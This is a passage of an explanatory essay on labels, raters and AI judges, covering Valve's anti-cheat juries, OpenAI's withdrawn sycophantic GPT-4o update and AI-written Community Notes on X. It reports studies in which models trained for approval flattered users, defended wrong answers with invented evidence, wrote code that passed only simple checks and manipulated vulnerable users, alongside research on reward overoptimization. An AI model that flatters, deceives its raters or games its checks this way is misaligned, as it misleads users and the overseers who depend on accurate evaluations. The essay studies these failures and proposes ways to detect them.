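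The same bias can enter AI safety labels. Suppose a developer tells raters to flag an answer only if it clearly gives dangerous help, and labels everything else safe. The "safe" examples will then include the dangerous answers that were hardest to recognize. A third option, "can't tell", would let the developer leave those answers out of training or send them to a specialist.

### Labels that ban nobody

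In August 2026, Valve began testing a system in which players label flagged scenes. They answer four questions about each scene, covering aim assistance, seeing through walls, scripts for "bunny hopping" (jumping to move faster) and bot-like behaviour, according to PCGURU. Their answers train VACnet but do not directly affect the suspect, Понікарчик reports.

A wrong answer therefore no longer bans anyone, which gives Valve less reason to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. However, none of the reports gives the wording of the answers, and if Valve kept the old wording, it also kept the bias. The new questions don't cover griefing, which often depends on the player's intent and is hard to judge from a few seconds. Short scenes should give VACnet more precise labels than one verdict on eight rounds, but they also remove context. A good shot looks suspicious on its own, while eight rounds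 might show that the player is just very good.

If the system selects every scene that testers review, they will never see the cheats it doesn't suspect, so their answers can correct only its false alarms. Adding a few scenes from player reports and a few chosen at random would fix this.

People have moved from making the final decision to supplying the training labels. In 2018, VACnet suggested cases and jurors decided them. Edgegap says that McDonald was unwilling to let software alone impose a permanent ban, however confident its prediction. In Counter-Strike 2, released in 2023, a system called VAC Live can cancel a match as soon as it detects a cheat. The game has since begun to name VACnet as the source of some bans, according to Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system*. A mistake in the labels can now affect a player without an investigator having a chance to catch it.

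In October 2026, players alleged that cheaters had found a way to exploit this. Antipov (2026) describes the supposed trap in *Читеры нашли способ банить честных игроков в CS2. Античит попал в ловушку*. One team announces that it will lose on purpose and throws smoke grenades over its own starting point. The opponents come for easy kills and shoot through the smoke, and around the seventh round VAC Live ends the match and penalises them. VACnet could plausibly mistake accurate fire at hidden targets for cheating, but an investigator who watched the replay would probably recognise the trap.

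But nobody has independently reproduced the trap or confirmed the number of victims, and Valve keeps VACnet's criteria secret. It is also unclear whether the affected players received a permanent ban or a temporary restriction, which under Valve's rules lasts at least a day. The reports came just after VAC Live began stopping many more matches, so some players may have blamed the smoke for an ordinary penalty. Valve accepts that its automatic systems make mistakes and says it reverses wrongful penalties.

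Whether the new labels have improved VACnet is still unknown. PlayGround.ru's *Valve возвращает "Патруль" в CS2* reports that Valve has said so little that news of the tool came partly from references in a game update's code. CSDB's *How Bad Is the CS2 Cheating Problem?* warns that any figure for the percentage of players who cheat is made up, because Valve publishes no data to calculate it from.

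In December 2026, GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reported that blatant cheaters, once present in every third match, had almost disappeared. That would be a large improvement, but blatant cheaters were always the easiest to catch. The labels also aren't the only possible cause, since Valve had confirmed in July that it fixed a bug that let some offenders escape VACnet's check, according to PlayGround.ru's *VAC ожил*.

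### OpenAI's flattering update

Unlike VACnet, which learned from jurors to judge other people, a chatbot learns from raters to please the raters themselves, so any weakness in their judgment shapes its behavior. The best-known example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which flattered or agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI described the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

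OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the company's rules and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine what the model learns. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and added newer data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

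A small weight can be enough to reverse what the model learns. Suppose that flattering the user lowers an answer's main reward by 0.3 and raises its thumbs reward by 1.5. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the main one has 1 − w, flattery changes the total by

−0.3 × (1 − w) + 1.5 × w

If the signal has a weight of 10%, flattery lowers the reward by 0.12 points, while at 20% it raises the reward by 0.06. Once the weight passes about 17%, training switches from discouraging flattery to rewarding it on every answer where the figures hold. These numbers are invented, but they show how OpenAI could add a usually informative signal and get a model that behaved quite differently.

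The thumbs signal also has a flaw that no game jury had, because users rate responses written to them, while Tribunal jurors judged strangers. A ChatGPT user who asks for an opinion on a business plan and is told it is brilliant is rating a compliment, and may not know for months whether the advice was any good.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the test and comparison results over the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user comparison was an especially poor safeguard because, like the new training signal, it would favour a flattering model if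 users liked flattery.

The update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas, and OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if other measurements were good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

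OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal. Several things changed at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery would have remained without that signal.

### Models that learn to persuade their raters

Experiments support the general point better than the GPT-4o episode does. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The bias was therefore in the labels before any model was trained on them.

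*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked at conflicts between people. Eleven leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as higher in quality and were more inclined to use that model again. A developer who measured only satisfaction or repeat visits would therefore have favored the model that gave worse advice.

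Training a model to win approval can also teach it to mislead people in ways that are harder to recognise than flattery. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval on difficult reading questions and programming problems that had right answers. People then had between three and ten minutes to check each answer. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

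The models learned to give wrong answers that looked right, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone, because these answers earned the same reward as right ones and were easier to produce. A longer time limit might have reduced the effect, but it would also have made each label more expensive.

A model can also behave well with most people and badly with a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others appropriately. Vulnerable users may have been easier to recognise in the simulation than they would be in real life. But if 2% of users were vulnerable, a developer who checked 50 random conversations would have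 a 36% chance of including none of them.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this kind of failure develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they then trained a language model against one of the smaller ones, its score kept rising, but the score from the large one rose and later fell. The true gain followed the curve

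R = d × (α − β × ln(d))

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks when d is about 4.5. By the time d reaches 12.2, it has all gone. More labels and a larger reward model delayed the decline in their experiments. A developer who watches only the score used in training would see steady progress the whole way.

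### Setting thresholds and finding what the model misses

The two kinds of system need different safeguards, but both benefit from keeping the labels separate from the action that follows. Jurors or raters can report how likely a violation is, and the company can then choose a threshold for each action. If W is the cost of acting wrongly and M is the cost of missing a real violation, acting makes sense when its probability exceeds

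W / (W + M)

If a wrongful permanent ban is 99 times as bad as a missed cheat, the threshold for a ban is 99%. If a wrongful one-day restriction is four times as bad, its threshold is 80%. An unnecessary human review might be a quarter as bad as a missed cheat, which would make the threshold for requesting one 20%. The same labels can be used with all three thresholds, but under Overwatch's rule, the standard for the harshest penalty also determined what VACnet learned.

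These thresholds only work if the model's probabilities are accurate, and a developer can't check that with flagged cases alone. Suppose a company reviews 500 random cases from 100,000 that its model classified as harmless and finds five violations. The best estimate is that the model missed about 1,000 violations, with a 95% range of roughly 320 to 2,330. If it had correctly flagged 900, it would be catching about 47% of violations, with a corresponding range of 28% to 74%. This check takes 500 reviews to find five violations, so a company that looks only at conviction rates will be tempted to cancel it.

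Random checks can't reveal violations that the reviewers overlook, so somebody also has to create cases with a known answer. Valve could ask employees to play with subtle cheats and see how many the testers and VACnet catch. An AI developer can plant a hidden bug in a working program or a false quotation in a good summary.

For a chatbot, the check also has to be something that training doesn't reward. A developer might keep a separate group of raters, whose labels never enter the training data, and have them compare the new model with the old one every few days. If the reward model's scores keep rising while these raters stop preferring the new version, training has probably gone past the peak of the curve. The developer should then return to an earlier version and collect labels on the answers that the reward model scored too highly. But separate raters with the same weaknesses as the original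 ones would also have liked the flattering GPT-4o, so some of them should have much more time, relevant expertise or access to the right answer.

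## Using AI as a participant in the jury

Few raters have both expertise and plenty of time, so platforms have begun to give some of the jury's work to AI. An AI system can write the material people judge, vote in their place, or help them reach their own verdicts. People can still reject a bad note written by an AI, but if AI also casts the votes, there may be no person to catch the mistake.

### How X lets AI write notes

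X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Anyone can apply to run one with an account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a contributor. Miller and colleagues describe the entry test, which covers the writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for harassment and abuse. For enough of the notes, a model must also predict that raters will think the note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 later submitted notes for rating.

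AI writers can only write notes on posts that X sends them. These are posts where users have requested a note or questioned the post in another way, such as by asking the chatbot Grok whether it is true. New writers get the smallest feed, about 430 posts a day with the strongest demand for a note. Writers with a good record get larger feeds, up to about 24,000 posts a day.

The number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

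(Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted

When X calculates a writer's hit rate, it leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can write the maximum of 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on the same measure, so X demands much more of an AI that writes in bulk than of a person.

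People still decide which notes appear. AI notes carry a label, but they go through the same ratings and bridging formula as notes written by people. Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes rather than who drafts them.

That argument matters more now that X writes more notes than anyone else. In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of visible notes over three weeks, and said that power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Five months later, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. If X's models also rated the notes, Community Notes would amount to a company fact-checking its own users.

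### Judging before the vote

Community Writer, X's own AI note writer, already contains several AI judges. Over four weeks in June 2026, it received 682,889 posts from the largest feed. One model predicted which posts could get a successful note and kept 116,649. The writing models drafted notes for 76,787 of those, and other models rejected most of the drafts, leaving 8,981 posts with a submitted note. Human raters found a note helpful on 946 of these posts.

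Another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

Screening drafts with models saves volunteers a great deal of time. But volunteers never see the rejected drafts, so their votes can't show how many good notes the models rejected. VACnet left a similar gap when it chose which players a jury would see. X could estimate how many good notes are lost by sending raters a random sample of rejected drafts. At ten ratings each, 300 drafts would take 3,000 ratings.

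### Do AI notes beat human ones?

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, compared AI and human notes in X's public data, using 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Of the AI notes, 18.0% earned Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes rated either Helpful or Not Helpful, 88.8% of the AI notes were Helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones.

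Those figures come from different sets of posts, because AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared the 1,614 notes it submitted with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

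This time the human notes did better, with 18.0% reaching Helpful status compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. Human notes reached that status about twice as often on these posts as in R Street's data, which suggests that much of the gap R Street found came from the choice of posts.

But the human notes also had a head start. X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Under the rule Laprevotte worked out, a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.50 scores 0.43 with 51 ratings but only 0.36 with 22. The threshold is 0.40, so the note would appear only in the first case.

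Li and Bakker tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they analysed individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and allowed for each rater's viewpoint. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

The researchers then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The average helpfulness score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones, but the difference in how many reached Helpful status was not statistically significant. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally 71.0% of the time, the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note higher 13.2% of the time.

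AI notes therefore seem to have a small advantage, though barely any among right-leaning raters. Some of it may come from reading order, since what people learned from the first note could have affected how they rated the next. The AI label may also have influenced them. The result covers only one AI writer, built on GPT-5-mini and Grok-4-fast, which newer models have since overtaken.

Li and Bakker and R Street both found that AI writers are bad at recognising when a post doesn't need a note. In Li and Bakker's test, raters who weren't fully satisfied gave "no note needed" as a reason in 36.6% of ratings on AI notes and 25.7% on human notes. R Street describes an AI note that correctly said where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, reported that an early AI writer's notes had been seen over 700,000 times in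 three weeks. According to R Street, the first version of that writer produced too many mediocre notes, and it improved after its developer added a stronger filter for satire.

AI's share of notes has grown quickly. R Street counted 12.7% for March, and by June, X's Community Writer alone was proposing 41% of notes. These shares can't show whether AI notes replaced human ones or added to them.

R Street uses its data to argue against European-style regulation of content moderation in the United States, for federal law that overrides some state AI rules, and for keeping Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. However, the study didn't compare platforms under different laws, so its figures are weak evidence for these positions. R Street's case against state rules also relies on its claim that small operators, often individuals, built the most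 productive AI writers. But R Street says elsewhere in the study that it couldn't determine who operated the accounts, and DiResta's later report points to X.

### Drafting with Grok

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When a contributor with a strong record of helpful notes flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. An AI model selects which suggestions to use and produces a new version for rating. The note's status locks after two weeks without a change.

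*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first three months, covering 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Final versions scored higher on average than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. The model adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. That may be sensible for a factual note, but it means an AI model decides which of the jurors' objections to act on.

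Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. A likely cause is too few ratings, since the median Collaborative Note had five raters and a note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed. Each new version starts with no ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version returned for the second. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% had no other proposed note.

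De and colleagues suggest carrying old ratings forward and using the people who rated both versions to estimate how much opinion has changed. An AI developer who edits answers after collecting labels needs to make a similar adjustment, because the labels were given to the unedited answers.

### Training a writer on community feedback

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed training AI writers through what they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The method would learn from everyone who rates notes and track how different kinds of people vote, unlike RLHF with a small group of hired raters.

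1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note.
2. Have the AI writer draft notes, and use the reward model to predict those people's ratings of each draft.
3. Calculate the bridging score that the predicted ratings would produce.
4. Train the writer to make high-scoring drafts more likely.
5. Submit its notes to real contributors, whose votes decide what appears and supply data for the next round.

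The last step gives people a chance to correct the reward model. For example, if the model has learned to overvalue confident writing, human raters can mark those notes down, but only if they notice the problem.

X's Community Writer, which learned partly from Community Notes data, comes close to this. Miller and colleagues describe the training only in general terms, so it isn't clear whether X simulates raters with different viewpoints as Li and colleagues proposed.

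Li and colleagues warned of four risks, and later studies have tested them very unevenly.

Persuasive but false notes remain the least tested. Li and Bakker's raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones, and the AI notes cited somewhat more credible sources. But raters fooled by a false note won't mark it as incorrect, and neither R Street nor Li and Bakker had experts check whether the notes were true.

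A false note can also do harm without winning the vote. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never published the note, but contributors could see it and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it.

Having so few authors could plausibly make notes more uniform, but these studies didn't measure whether AI notes are becoming more alike. Li and Bakker did find that AI notes were longer than human ones, averaging 36 words compared with 27, and harder to read. A direct test would track how similar notes by different AI writers are to one another, using human notes on the same posts for comparison.

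**Rater overload** has received the most attention. R Street counted 304 ratings for every Helpful AI note and 908 for every Helpful human note. The difference is threefold because AI notes succeeded about twice as often and human notes received about 1.5 times as many ratings each. Fewer ratings per AI note isn't necessarily more efficient, because a note can receive few ratings by arriving late. R Street also estimated that raters spent 6,900 hours on AI notes that they considered unnecessary.

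**Discouraged volunteers** are harder to detect. People kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI writers expanded, but R Street's data end in March 2026, before AI wrote close to half the notes. In June, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues think contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some may instead have stopped trying to compete, or never seen the post. X could check whether people write less after an AI has written a note before they could on several posts.

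### Voting in people's place

R Street proposes using AI raters to address the shortage of human ones. Several models would represent different political viewpoints, and X would label the AI ratings and give them less weight than human ratings.

X would have to limit the combined weight of all closely related models, however many accounts they used, rather than just reduce the weight of each vote. If the errors of any two copies of a model have a correlation of 0.8, then 100 copies provide about as much information as 1.25 independent votes. An AI rater trained on the same data as an AI writer might also share its blind spots and approve its mistakes.

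Counter-Strike has already had an AI juror. A hobbyist built HestiaNet, a bot that judged Overwatch cases as if it were a human investigator, and reported a success rate of 98%. How impressive that is depends on the base rate, here the share of suspects who were really cheating. Suppose the 98% means that 98 of every 100 players the bot convicted were cheats. The formula is

share of convictions that are right = g × h / (g × h + (1 − g) × f)

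where g is the share of suspects who cheat, h is the share of cheats the bot convicts, and f is the share of innocent players it convicts. Suppose that h is 90%. If 90% of suspects are cheats, as they might be in cases that VACnet selected, the bot could convict one innocent player in six and still be right 98% of the time. If only 20% are cheats, which is more like the cases from player reports, the same success rate means it convicts about one innocent player in 220.

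The 98% might instead measure how often the bot agreed with Overwatch's final verdicts. It would then have the same weakness as the Tribunal's agreement scores. When juries convicted 95% of VACnet's suspects, a program that convicted everybody could have scored 95%. A useful test would report results separately for guilty and innocent players, using cases whose answers didn't depend on the bot's own vote.

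An AI juror can also contaminate training data. Valve trained VACnet on Overwatch verdicts, so a bot's votes in such a system could be used to train another model, as happens when paid raters copy a chatbot's answers.

### When AI judges appear to beat people

Developers often test an AI judge by comparing it with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's scores. This can make the AI look better than it is. Suppose five people score an answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An AI that scores it 3 matches the median exactly, although no two people agree. But the AI matches only one of the five people, and that person matches the median just as well.

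*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in three sets of human ratings from software engineering: 1,163 summaries of code, 400 commit messages (programmers' descriptions of a change) and 124 pieces of code that students rated for readability. Between three and nine people rated each item. As with kappa, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

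On the half of the commit messages where people disagreed most, GPT-4 reached 0.63 agreement with the median human score for how well a message explained the reason for a change. When He et al. held out each person in turn and compared that person with the median of the others, human agreement was 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant. This comparison is fairer than using people's agreement with one another, which was only 0.40 and made GPT-4 seem far better.

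Comparing an AI with people on items those people disputed also gives the AI a false advantage. Researchers pick the items because those particular people disagreed, which guarantees that they will look inconsistent. Anyone who took no part in the selection, including another human, has the same advantage. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people by 0.43 at judging whether the content was adequate. When the researchers put a held-out human in the AI's place, that person appeared to win by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30.

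Across all items, the best AI judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline, although the difference for readability could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. Two systems that combine several AI judgments did about as well as people on readability, but not on most of the other tests. Developers have since released stronger models that may do better, but the same unfair comparison would still favor them.

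Agreement with people also isn't the right target for every task. If a program can test the code by running it, the test result should overrule both the AI judge and the human raters. For readability, the developer wants to know people's opinions, so an AI that disagrees with them is wrong by definition.

### Helping jurors without deciding for them

Li and colleagues suggest having two AI models argue about a note. One would look for errors, misleading sources and gaps in the reasoning, and the other would defend it. A human rater would then decide which model made the better case. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise systems whose work they couldn't easily check alone.

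Simpler help may be enough in many cases. X's Community Writer already compares images of a post with images of the pages a note cites, to check whether a supposedly old photograph in the post also appears on those pages. X could show that evidence to raters, who now have to look for it themselves.

The danger is that raters will copy the assistant. Suppose raters alone are right 70% of the time and the assistant is right 90%. If raters always follow its advice, their accuracy rises to 90%, but they catch none of its mistakes. A developer should include some cases where the assistant is known to be wrong and measure how often raters overrule it. Private votes before and after the advice, as on a discussion panel, would also show how many raters changed their answers.

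Li and colleagues also propose reusing notes that people have approved when the same claim appears in another post. Raters might then need to judge only whether the old note fits the new post, which should be quicker than checking the facts again. A bad match could still mislead readers, for example if an accurate note about an old photograph appeared under a similar but recent one.

### Which human votes to keep, and how many

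AI can take over checks with a clear answer, such as whether a link works or a quotation appears in its source. People's votes are still needed when the developer wants to measure their opinion, including on tone, taste and whether a correction is worth making. People are also better placed to judge new slang, breaking events and complaints that the AI itself has made a mistake. Participants in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought community-based verification could cover more claims than professional fact-checkers can, but worried about uneven quality, bias and slow publishing.

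For routine labels, a random sample of human votes can correct the AI's overall results. Suppose an AI judge examines 100,000 answers and decides that 30% break a rule. People then check 500 of them at random. They flag 22 answers that the AI had passed and clear 7 that it had flagged. The corrected estimate is

30% + (22 − 7) / 500 = 33%

with a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. Without the AI's labels, the same 500 votes would give a margin of about 4.1 points, and the developer would need around 1,900 votes to match the smaller one. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It stops helping if the AI and the people disagree too often. In this example, once they disagreed on more than about 22% of answers, the developer would get a better estimate by ignoring the AI.

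The number of votes a developer needs depends on the precision they want and hardly at all on how many answers the AI has judged. Five hundred votes would work about as well for a million answers as for 100,000. But the developer needs a separate sample for each language or subject where the AI might behave differently. They also need to search specifically for rare violations, because 500 random answers will usually contain none of a kind that occurs once in 1,000.

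With one vote per answer, a developer can't tell whether the AI is wrong or people simply disagree. The fairer comparison from He and colleagues needs at least four raters per item, or six if separate groups select the disputed items and test the AI on them. A developer could collect six votes on 100 of the 500 answers and one on each of the others, for a total of 1,000 votes per subject. Five subjects would then need 5,000 votes, instead of the 100,000 needed for one human label on every answer. The developer should repeat the check whenever the AI judge or the model it judges changes.

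This sampling can correct a percentage, but it doesn't correct the individual labels that nobody checked. Answers that have serious consequences, or on which the AI is unsure, each need human votes. Every published note on Community Notes is in that category, so X can use AI to avoid wasting ratings on hopeless drafts, but each note it publishes still needs about ten human ratings.
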